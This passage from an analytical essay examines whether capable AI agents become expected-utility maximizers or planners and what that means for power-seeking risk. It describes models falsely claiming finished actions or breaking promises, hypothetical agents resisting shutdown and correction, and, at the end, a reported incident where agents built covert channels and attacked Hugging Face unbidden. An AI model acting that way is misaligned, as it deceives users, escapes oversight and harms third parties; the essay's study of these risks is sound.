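Even if an agent can avoid dominated strategies while keeping gaps in its preferences, such agents will be rare if training tends to close the gaps. Resolute agents with cyclic preferences will likewise be rare if training tends to remove the cycles. A forecast about real AI systems therefore depends on whether training and use push them toward or away from a single utility function, and how strongly.

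### Grace's argument from waste

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents face pressure toward coherence. She was answering the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour, even twitching on the ground, fits some utility function. Knowing that a system maximizes expected utility therefore does not seem to help people predict what it will do or judge whether it is dangerous.

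Grace replies that a fact can leave every behaviour possible and still make some behaviours much more likely. She also argues that an agent's preferences aren't just a summary of what it does. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the disagreement.

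Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what he had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that fits all three choices. But if the program's actual goals are a gym membership, a better membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

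Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The agent may notice the conflict and repair its own preferences. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, may remove the conflict. Or the agent may lose out to competitors that waste less. She concentrates on the first and expects the other two to work similarly.

Grace also guesses what a repaired agent would be like. Suppose a creature has no preference about whether to trade blue balls for a red one at any rate between ten and fifteen to one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a taste for some peculiar sequence of red and blue. It would then be much the same as before, but its efforts would cancel out less often, so it would push the world more forcefully in one direction.

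Grace calls the creature indifferent, but in the terms used here it has a preferential gap, since it prefers fifteen blue balls to ten but has no preference between either amount and a red ball. It could swap fifteen blue balls for a red one, then swap that for ten blue ones, and end up five balls worse off. Valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones would prevent this. So would Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, because the creature would refuse the ten blue balls. Avoiding the loss gives the creature a reason to adopt one of these repairs, but not a reason to prefer the fixed exchange rate. That rate may be easier to learn because the creature doesn't have to remember its past trades, and the previous section described conditions in which filling gaps brings a further gain.

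Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly, because nobody knows how strongly training and use push agents toward a single utility function. Humans still make inconsistent choices between Allais's lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. And if a system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, it may have no inconsistency to repair.

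Its user might still want to change it. In another of Grace's examples, the user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his AI, which values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, buys one for $15. Together they have wasted money, even though the AI isn't incoherent. Pressure from users seems likely to matter a great deal for commercial systems. But it pushes a system toward its user's preferences, and if those have gaps or include a wish to stick to plans, satisfying the user doesn't require a single utility function.

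### What full immunity would cost

Bales asked in 2023 whether the effort that goes into building a highly capable system would make it immune to money pumps. Developers will work hard on such systems, competition will weed out the weaker ones, and AI will help improve its successors. Bales accepts that this would probably make a system less exploitable. He doubts that it would remove every exploitable preference, because full immunity would bring small benefits and considerable drawbacks.

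Bales begins with company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Democracies can cycle in a similar way when parties with different preferences take turns in government. Bales infers that the cycles rarely cause serious harm or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm, though he describes this part of his case as "handwavey".

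Another possible explanation is that boards make plans. A board that has chosen X usually starts carrying it out and doesn't vote on Z the following week unless something has changed. An outsider who wanted to lead it round the cycle would have to get it to reopen one settled question after another. If this is what protects boards, then a board is an agent that keeps its cyclic preferences and avoids most of the losses by not reconsidering.

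The benefits of immunity are limited because a merely possible trader does no harm. To exploit the coffee drinker, someone has to know her preferences, want her coins and have the right cups to offer. An agent can also face a bad sequence of choices by chance, but that only justifies protection against sequences that are likely to arise. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent can usually do so in other ways, which work even if the agent satisfies every axiom. Fraudsters use false information, investors use superior knowledge, and states use threats.

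Bales leaves open whether AI systems would exploit each other differently, for instance if an adversary could read a system's source code. The difference could be large, because a trader who finds a weakness in a widely used model could exploit every copy of it, rather than just one person.

On the other side, Bales counts three costs:

- Developers could spend the same effort on something else. Training a system to reason about financial markets may save it more money than making its preferences consistent.
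- Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Some researchers argue that merely acting as if one maximized is no easier, because an agent that always makes the right choice must somehow have solved the same problem. Bales notes that a coarser description or an approximation can make the task manageable.
- An AI that builds its successor may not want the successor to be consistent. If the coffee drinker designed an agent without her cycle, it might prefer cup A to cup C and pay a coin to get A. By her standards, it would be paying for a worse cup.

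Whether it is worth checking decisions for money pumps depends on how often an agent meets one. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a money pump that costs the agent $50. The average loss is half a cent per decision, so a check that costs one cent isn't worth making. If the agent moved to a market full of skilled adversaries, where one decision in 100 involved such a pump, the average loss would be 50 cents and the check would be well worth making.

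Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation pushes a system to approximate an expected-utility maximizer, though not necessarily closely, especially in situations it often meets and in those where others might really exploit it. This is a weaker claim than the coherence argument needs. He thinks even this weaker claim is unsupported for the Continuity axiom, because no true money pump supports that axiom.

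The weaker claim is plausible, but a planning agent can satisfy it too. An agent that deliberates well about the options its plans leave open will choose much as a maximizer would in most familiar situations. The situations in which it departs from maximization are more informative than how often it does so. Planning theory predicts departures when a somewhat better option turns up after the agent has settled a question, particularly if reconsidering would take much time or effort.

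### Preferences in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide some evidence about whether training pushes agents toward a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then showed each model pairs of them and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, because a model's answers can vary.

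They then fitted a utility function that allows for this variation. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 0.5 on average and the spreads are 0.3 and 0.4, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one set of numbers accounts for most of the model's choices.

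| What they tested | How they measured it | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively a model chooses, and whether rewording changes its answer | More decisive and more consistent |
| Transitivity | How often three outcomes form a cycle | Less often, and under 1% of the time in the largest models |
| A single utility function | How well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices | Better predictions |
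| Expected utility | The difference between a lottery's utility and the weighted average for its outcomes | A smaller difference |
| Valuing means | Whether a state's utility reflects its chance of leading to a good result, in 20 two-step scenarios | A closer match |
| Acting on preferences | How often a free-form answer names the option with the highest utility | More often, and over 60% of the time in the largest models |

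If a model chose at random, three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. But a trader looking for strict cycles in the largest models would find few. The pattern in the scenarios disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' answers depended on which events they treated as causes of which others.

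But a planning agent could produce all these results, because she too may weigh options by expected utility when she deliberates. Each question in the study is separate from the others, so a model never has to decide whether to stick with an earlier choice.

The evidence for completeness is the weakest, because the method forces a choice and so can't detect a gap in preferences. Someone who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album will still answer "A" or "B" if she has to. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as one proxy for completeness. But a model that chooses each of two outcomes half the time might be indifferent between them, be unable to rank them, or always pick whichever option comes first.

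Testing small improvements could distinguish the first two cases. Suppose a model always prefers an egg with an extra dollar to an egg alone, and an album with an extra dollar to an album alone, but picks eggs and albums equally often, whichever comes with the dollar. The formula can't fit this pattern. A dollar can settle the choice between two eggs, and between two albums, only if the spreads are small compared with the value of a dollar. But then it should also settle the choice between an egg and an album of equal utility. A set of 500 very different outcomes contains few such comparisons, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that a model has no gaps.

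A broader criticism is that a model may not have stable preferences to measure. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Murray Shanahan's observation that a small change in a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Averaging over many versions of a question can reveal a stable tendency, but that tendency may not determine what the model does in a particular conversation.

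In the study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The utilities and the denial are both outputs of the model, so only further tests of its behaviour could show which better predicts what it would do if lives were at stake.

Another result counts more directly against a stable maximizer. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, and the hyperbolic fit was more accurate for larger models. Such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future, as they emphasize, but it also tends to make preferences change as time passes.

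Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the delayed sum is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because these are worth about $107 and $77 to it now. If it does nothing for a year, its preference will reverse. It therefore has a reason to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did, or to make a plan and keep to it. Mazeika and colleagues only asked models to choose between money now and money later, so they didn't observe a reversal. Also, a model that answers a question about a delay isn't waiting for anything.

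Models have become far more capable since early 2025, so these figures don't describe current systems. If the trends continued, newer models should answer such questions even more consistently.

### Whether more capable systems are a "hot mess"

There are also reasons to expect the opposite trend. Bales mentions that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can distinguish more possibilities and have more detailed preferences about them, so its preferences have more ways to conflict. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein discussed this idea in connection with AI in 2023. *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) reports tests of how incoherence changes with intelligence and scale.

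One test used a survey in which some people judged how intelligent various entities were and others judged how much of a "hot mess" they were. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, among living creatures, AI models and human organizations alike. The survey measured people's impressions, and people know far more about the conflicting aims of a university than about those of an ant, so the ant may seem more coherent than it is.

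The experiments on models measure incoherence more exactly, as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A rifle that always hits ten centimetres to the left has bias, and one that scatters its shots around the target has variance. On a synthetic task with long sequences of steps, larger models had much less bias but only slightly less variance.

This can make a better model count as less coherent. Suppose a small model has 80 units of error from bias and 20 from variance, while a large one has 20 from bias and 15 from variance. The large model makes about a third as much error in total and has less variance. But its incoherence is 43%, compared with 20% for the small model, because variance accounts for 15 of its 35 units of error.

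So this result doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked short questions and built the variation into their utility model, whereas the newer study counts variance over a long sequence as incoherence. A model could rank outcomes clearly and still carry out long tasks erratically.

Variance in an agent's choices does not show that it violates the axioms. An agent that tosses a coin between two equally good options has high variance but may satisfy all of them, while one that goes round the coffee drinker's cycle the same way every time violates them with no variance. Thornley's design for shutdown even relies on the agent choosing randomly between lives of different lengths.

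The source of the variance matters for planning theory. A planner may choose arbitrarily between two routes and then follow one to the end, so its runs differ even though each is orderly. An agent without stable plans may keep switching between the routes during a single run. Both agents vary from one run to the next, but only the second has the problem that plans are supposed to solve. A measure based only on errors doesn't distinguish between them.

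### Planning ahead inside the network

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) tested whether models also look further ahead, using rhymes and answers to questions. At the end of the line before the rhyme, Maar et al. added a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. This could make the next line end in a particular rhyme, such as "-ight". It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so it did more than force in a new final word. They found the effect in models with as few as a billion parameters, small by current standards.

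The rhyme works somewhat like the traveller's intention to be in New York, in that it is in place before the time comes to act on it and shapes the earlier steps. But a maximizer that looks ahead would also choose its words to suit the ending. To tell the two apart, we would need to see whether the model changes course when a better rhyme becomes available halfway through the line. Changing the target at the start doesn't test that. A line of verse is also a very short project, so the result doesn't show that a model settles in advance what it will do an hour later.

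*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies the sub-goals of larger tasks rather than rhymes, and cites both Bratman's book and the 1988 architecture. It reports attempts to read a model's sub-goal from its internal activity and to change the sub-goal by intervening there. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges whether the reading, or the text produced after the intervention, matches the target. Such methods could be useful for studying commitment. If researchers could follow a sub-goal through a long task, they could see whether it persists when a rival option appears or whether the model works it out again at every step.

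### Whether these states are intentions

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to having intentions. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams distinguishes believing that there is beer in the fridge, which is an attempt to represent its contents correctly, from intending to put beer there, which leads someone to change them. He asks whether models contain states like intentions, which represent an action before it happens and help to control it. After considering features such as planning and commitment, he concludes that current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects and fall short in others. He doubts that the question has a clean yes-or-no answer.

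Goldstein and Levinstein also leave the matter open. In favour of intentions, they point to coding agents, language models with access to tools such as code editors. These agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it, breaking a large job into parts, running tests and trying again when something fails. On the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, it seems natural to treat the agent's current plan as its intention.

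There are three reservations about attributing intentions to a trained agent. The first is that the user sets its goals. This doesn't seem to be a strong reason to deny that it has intentions, since Millgram's battalion commander also gets her objectives from someone else and still has to plan how to achieve them. The second is that each session starts without memory of earlier ones. This limits how long an intention can last, although an agent that saves its plan to a file can resume it in a later session. The third is more serious: training may produce only a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. But this is as much a problem for the utility model as for planning theory, because such a patchwork needn't fit either.

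Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to answer the worry about instability. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the behaviour. The first answer fits the planning model better, since on that model the order in an agent's behaviour lies in what it is doing at the time. The second would suit a single utility function, but "pleasing the user" covers so many actions that we can predict little from it until we know what pleases the particular user.

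*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, is more sceptical. It finds "no strong evidence" that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people sometimes attribute to them. It discusses intentionality partly in the philosopher's sense of being about something, and argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this doesn't show that the model uses them intentionally. That seems correct, but a system that doesn't use words intentionally could still have states that function as plans.

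*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether researchers can identify such states by looking inside a model. It criticizes a method that lists the roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, and counts an internal state as an intention if it plays the roles listed for intentions and not those listed for the other two. It objects that "ecological worries" undermine the tools researchers would use for this, so they also need evidence from behaviour. Researchers need that evidence anyway to tell planning from maximization, because they can find out whether an agent sticks to its decisions only by giving it a chance to reconsider.

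### Promises a model can't keep

In October 2026, Tang, Shen and colleagues studied a simpler requirement in *Empty Commitments*. They gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. In the basic set-up, the model had no tools and would run again only if the user wrote another message, so it couldn't send a reminder. In 45.9% of responses, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters still promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they hadn't. The rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3.

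A much larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked. However, Tang and colleagues also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the responses, including its own. Compared with human annotators, it tended to flag too many responses. Even if the judge was wrong in every such disagreement, the smaller models would have failed at least 31.5% of the time.

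Bratman's demand that plans be consistent with the agent's beliefs helps to explain these failures. When Tang and colleagues told the smaller models that they couldn't act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Missing information may therefore have caused many of the bad promises, but it doesn't explain the failures that remained after the models were given the facts.

The other demand is means–end coherence. In a second set-up, the models had a tool for scheduling reminders, and a promise could be kept only if the model used the tool before ending its reply. The smaller models skipped this step for 7.6% of the promises that required it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for more details. GPT-6.1 Sol skipped it for 1.2%. Telling the smaller models when they would run again didn't make them skip it less often.

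The smaller models may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" without any intention of doing so, because such a sentence usually follows such a request. This is at least as likely as their having intentions and managing them badly. The results therefore count against treating a model's stated commitments as a guide to what it will do. They don't favour the utility model, since a maximizer that cared about helping its user would also have scheduled the reminder.

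Tang and colleagues cite other 2026 work on promises that models could have kept. Shi and colleagues found that models break public promises when doing so benefits them, and Shin found that models accept instructions about how to do a task and then ignore them. Liu and Gabriel, and separately Zhang and colleagues, tested "prospective memory" and found that agents fail to act on delayed intentions.

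A maximizer that puts no value on keeping its word would be expected to break a promise when it gains by doing so, but McClennen's resolute agent would not. Such a breach is weaker evidence against Bratman's account than against McClennen's, because Bratman requires an agent to reconsider when she would obviously do better by changing her plan, and because an agent that never meant to keep its promise hasn't changed its plan. An agent that forgets to act hasn't compared its plan with any alternative, so its failure fits neither an ideal maximizer nor a well-designed planner.

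### Plans that fail

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) checked plans step by step. It described 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as moving packages by truck and plane or assigning patients to hospital beds. A formal model of each task determined which actions were possible. Ten of the tasks had no solution, for example because the only truck in the destination city was missing.

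They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, with several prompting methods and agent designs. The best combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it had to write out a complete plan before acting, but the best solved only 40% when acting one step at a time. Acting step by step should in principle have been no harder, because an agent could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. It could also check the state of the world at any point, but only 7.3% of actions followed such a check. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended when the agent tried something impossible.

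The systems were especially bad at recognizing when a task had no solution, and did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the systems with Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, and add that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes that it can't achieve the goal.

The comparison with bold agents only partly fits. A bold agent in Tileworld finishes a plan it has already made, whereas Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that these agents commit to each action before they have a complete plan. Only the agent's own actions change anything in these tasks, so it never has to respond to a new opportunity. The failures show that the agents monitor their own progress poorly, and the 1988 design did not specify how such monitoring should work.

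The gap between writing a plan and acting step by step is more relevant, because it suggests that these models benefit from settling the whole course of action before they start. Asking models to sketch subgoals first raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45% to 65%, but slightly lowered the smaller Gemini model's. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All of these findings are compatible with expected-utility maximization.

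These figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that were not trained to reason at length, because developers had designed the prompting methods for such models. They note that models with that training may behave differently.

### A test that would separate the models

A utility maximizer and a planner could both become more consistent, choose rhymes in advance and write out plans. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer an agent a better option after it has settled on a plan. Drift created such an option in Cheng and colleagues' navigation games with people.

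Researchers could test whether a coding agent's plan affects its choices beyond changing the work that remains by comparing two copies of the same model. One copy plans to build a program with a certain software library and completes half of the work. The other receives the half-finished code and the same facts about the task, but not the plan. Researchers then tell both copies about another library. Suppose that finishing with the old library would take forty minutes, while switching and finishing with the new one would take thirty. If the second copy switches and the first carries on, the plan itself is affecting the choice. If the copies always choose alike, researchers can model the agent as a maximizer without mentioning the plan.

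A difference between the copies wouldn't by itself show that the first has intentions like those Bratman describes. Language models tend to continue the text they are given, so a written plan might keep the agent on course just by being there. To test this, researchers could vary the size of the improvement and the time available for thinking. A good planner would ignore a saving of two minutes when a deadline was close, but reconsider if it could save three hours. An agent that was only continuing the text would have no particular reason to treat the two cases differently.

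## What follows for the claim that capable agents optimize the state of the world

Knowing whether a coding agent sticks to its first choice of software library would help people predict how it chooses, but they would also want to know what it is trying to bring about and how far it would go. The claim that capable AI systems will be world-state optimizers is about both, and the usual argument for it has four steps.

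| Step | Main reason to accept it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent will be coherent, in the sense that it avoids dominated strategies | Dominated strategies waste resources, which creates the pressure Grace describes | Bales argues that full protection has small benefits and considerable costs |
| A coherent agent will choose as if it maximized expected utility | The money pumps for the axioms | Resolute agents and agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies too |
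| A utility maximizer will care about the state of the world | Developers want systems that get results | The representation theorem allows outcomes of any kind |
| An agent that cares about the state of the world will seek power | Resources and survival help with most goals | How much they help depends on the goal |

The results about planning and incomplete preferences mostly bear on the first two steps. But an agent that isn't a utility maximizer can still seek power. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and staples and has a preferential gap between them, so that no single utility function fits its preferences. Every function in the set that represents those preferences still scores more of both higher. Extra wire would let the machine make more of both, so it has a reason to take the wire, just as a machine with a fixed exchange rate between the two does. The third step matters more, because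 an agent's utility function might have nothing to do with wire or anything else that power helps to get.

### A utility function for twitching

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, attacks the third step with the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything that has happened, including what the robot has done. Shah gives the robot this utility function:

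U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets a utility of 1 at every moment by twitching, and no other action would get it more. It therefore maximizes utility, and nobody can exploit it. We can construct a utility function in the same way for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", or for one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, then learning that a machine maximizes one does not rule out any behaviour.

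According to Shah, adding that the machine is intelligent doesn't help, because it might predict the world very accurately without its predictions influencing its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and isn't part of the theorems.

In a comment on the post, Shah also argues that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous even in a universe without chance, where it could predict everything exactly. An agent there would never face a lottery, so Continuity and Independence would not constrain its preferences, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if a consistent ranking were enough to show that a machine will take over the world.

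The choice of utility function matters greatly once the robot can affect its own future. Suppose its battery will last three more seconds. It could twitch until the battery runs out, or take a second to plug itself in and then twitch for nine seconds.

| What earns utility | Twitch until the battery dies | Plug in, then twitch |
|---|---|---|
| Every second of twitching | 3 | 9 |
| Every second of twitching, until the robot does anything else | 3 | 0 |

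A robot that earns utility from every twitch plugs itself in, and has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. A robot that loses all further utility by pausing lets its battery run down. Until the robot came near a socket, both functions would have fitted everything it did. (Shah's formula amounts to the first row, so it describes the simple twitcher only if the robot runs forever, which he says he had assumed. A commenter suggested something like the second row as a correction.)

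So even an observer who knows that the robot maximizes a function involving twitches can't tell whether it will protect its power supply. He also has to know whether the robot is trying to produce twitches or just twitching.

### Preferences about states and about histories

A world state is how things are at one moment. A history is the whole course of events, including how the agent brought them about. Much of the dispute depends on whether the agent has preferences about world states or histories.

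If the outcomes are world states, the theorem rules out a lot of behavior. The coffee drinker who trades around her cycle ends up in the same state as before, except with three fewer coins. But if the outcomes are histories, she might prefer histories in which she trades in a circle, so she gets something she values for her coins.

Counting only preferences over states leaves out things people care about. Suppose two hospitals end the year with the same patients alive and well, but one of them operated on people without asking. Someone who cares about consent prefers the other hospital's history, even if no trace of the difference remains. Shah accepts that the theorem becomes more interesting when it is about states, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences will be limited to states.

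Shah has said in later discussion that coherence arguments can support stronger conclusions when combined with another assumption, for example that the agent values some resource only as a means. The money pumps rely on an assumption of this kind, that losing a coin leaves the agent worse off. This is reasonable for most agents anyone would call capable, but it already presupposes that they have ends the resource serves.

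### Agents that already have goals

Several commenters on the post replied that it misses the purpose of the coherence argument. On their reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and asks what it will be like if it pursues them well. The argument assumes that Robert, the hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible, and shows that he should therefore be willing to pay the same price per life everywhere. Shah notes that Omohundro's paper also starts with goals, defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

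This reply is right about the theorems. But if having goals is an assumption, the argument requires some other reason to expect AI systems to have goals, particularly goals about the state of the world.

One argument from commenters is that a machine can't store a separate utility for every possible history, because the table would be larger than the physical universe, so its behaviour has to come from something more compact. That excludes most of the strange utility functions Shah's construction allows, but not the twitching robot's, which is very simple. Shah does think that a utility function a machine explicitly represents would have to be fairly simple and would usually lead to goal-directed behaviour.

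Training provides a better reason to expect capable agents to optimize the state of the world. A reinforcement-learning environment that rewards results gives little reward to strategies that cycle through the same states. A preference for particular histories would normally reduce an agent's reward, so training would tend to remove it. Shah himself came to think that powerful systems trained by deep reinforcement learning are likely to be goal-directed.

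The third step then becomes an empirical claim about how developers train their systems. This claim is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument's. An agent that developers reward for finishing a task within an hour has been trained to care about results, or to act as if it does. That doesn't imply that the agent cares about the state of the world after the hour, or in places the task doesn't affect.

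### How much power a goal calls for

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) examines the last step, from having goals to seeking power. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that a superintelligent agent would pursue it. He then supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices it is more likely to make simply because it is rational.

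He finds a tendency to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that give it more options later. To see where the preference for options comes from, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a room where the agent can choose among nine. If its utilities for the ten outcomes are random and independent, its favourite is equally likely to be any of them, so it takes the door to the room nine times out of ten.

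Gallow doesn't find a similar tendency to gather resources or pursue the other things that the philosopher Nick Bostrom says almost any agent would want. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

An agent can keep its options open without gaining power over anyone, for example by buying a refundable train ticket. A planner also has a reason to settle questions early, which means giving up options, as people did in the navigation games when they chose paths that committed them to one destination. But nobody picks an AI system's desires at random. If developers mostly train systems on difficult, long-running tasks, resources may help with nearly all the goals those systems acquire, even if they wouldn't help with most of the goals a system could have.

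### What planning could limit

A planner's aims can be limited. The traveller's plan for New York ends when she gets home, and it doesn't cover how the rest of the world should go. A world-state optimizer never finishes in this way, because it can always make the world a little better by its own standard or more likely to stay that way.

Planners may also stop looking for improvements. Suppose a robot's plan to deliver a parcel has a 0.99 chance of working and is worth 20 if it works. Also taking a second van, which belongs to someone else, would raise the chance to 0.999, a gain of 0.009 × 20 = 0.18. A maximizer with unlimited computing power and no other concerns would take the van. A robot that loses 0.2 by thinking about the option does better not to consider it, and Boella's rule for when to stop planning would have this effect.

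Not all planners have this protection, since Pollock's agent keeps looking for gains and accepts any it finds. The protection is also temporary. If better hardware reduces the cost of thinking about the van to 0.02, the robot has good reason to think about it and then take it.

The option filter in the 1988 architecture removes only options that conflict with the agent's plans. Taking a second van is compatible with delivering a parcel, and extra money and computing power are compatible with almost any plan, so the filter would pass all of these options on to deliberation. If the plan specified which van to use, taking another would conflict with it, and the robot would consider doing so only if the override let the option through. Planning can therefore limit an agent's means, provided that someone has put the limits into the plans.

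Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini give a different reason for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). The language agents they describe keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text and use a language model to reason about them. Developers can state a goal in words, whereas an older system would have had to learn it from rewards that might not capture what the developers wanted. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. People can also read a language agent's plans and predict its behaviour much as they would predict a person's.

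Their argument assumes that the written goals and plans control what the agent does. But the language model inside it has tendencies from training, and if developers train the model with rewards for completing tasks, the problem that stating goals in words was meant to avoid can return. Readable plans make an agent safer only if somebody reads them in time to act.

### Risk without a utility function

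Some arguments for expecting dangerous AI don't mention utility functions. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about systems that use models of the world to plan how to achieve their objectives, and then act on those plans. Their models represent how gaining power over people would affect their plans. The systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

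Carlsmith argues that developers will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to. He thinks systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. On his argument, some deployed systems will then seek power, and this could grow until humanity permanently loses control. Each premise is open to dispute, but none requires an agent to have complete preferences or obey Independence. The argument would apply to an agent with the 1988 architecture and enough skill.

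*P₂B* goes further and tries to derive the search for power from planning itself. It defines planning broadly, as using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions and taking the actions that are predicted to turn out well. A planner that can't reach its goal in one obvious step has to leave the rest to someone, usually its own future self, so it has reason to make that future self well informed and well equipped. Looking up from a phone to find the door handle is a small example, because it gives one's future self the information needed to open the door.

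Staying in operation, gathering resources and guarding against changes to one's goals are then all ways of getting more or better planning towards the goal. "P₂B" is short for "Plan to P₂B Better", which refers to itself because an improved planner will look for ways to improve again.

*P₂B* concedes that its claim is close to trivial, because "planner" and "better" are such broad terms, but defends it as a useful way to organize the subject. It also accepts that a planner should act directly when an obvious action leads to the goal. The derivation shows why resources would be useful to an agent with a distant goal, but it doesn't show that getting more of them will be worth the trouble, and it won't be for the robot with a parcel to take next door.

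One commenter doubted that planning is the source of the problem. A machine that looked up the best action for every situation in a table couldn't improve its planning, yet it would still tend to keep itself running if that led to better outcomes. Shah's example suggests that planning alone doesn't create the problem either. Google Maps plans routes very well but doesn't pursue any outcome, because a person decides whether to follow the route. A critic replied that Google Maps works inside a model someone gave it, whereas a generally intelligent planner would build its own. And if people follow a plan they can't understand, it makes little difference that they carry it out instead of the machine.

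These examples suggest that the danger comes from acting effectively towards distant outcomes, whether or not the agent plans. Planning is a concern because it is the most practical way for a limited agent to do that.

### Plans that resist correction

A request to stop may not be enough to make a planner reconsider. Suppose a supervisor tells Rosie, the repair robot, to leave the terminal alone. Stopping conflicts with her plan, so unless her override responds to supervisors, her filter blocks that option and she carries on, even though she has no preference against stopping.

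A maximizer might carry on because it expects a better result from finishing, which makes it harder to correct than Rosie. Rosie's designer can change a setting in her override, and Rosie has no reason to interfere if she thinks only about the repair. A maximizer that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it, which is the difficulty Thornley's shutdown proposal is meant to remove. But the argument of *P₂B* also applies to Rosie if she looks far enough ahead, because with new settings she might never finish the repair.

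Stability can also make an agent safer. If Rosie has settled on using only the tools she was given, a stable plan keeps her from using a master key she finds. Whether stability helps or harms depends on what she has settled on and what makes her reconsider it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The behavior of a large group of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on most of these arguments. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks and meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organization METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

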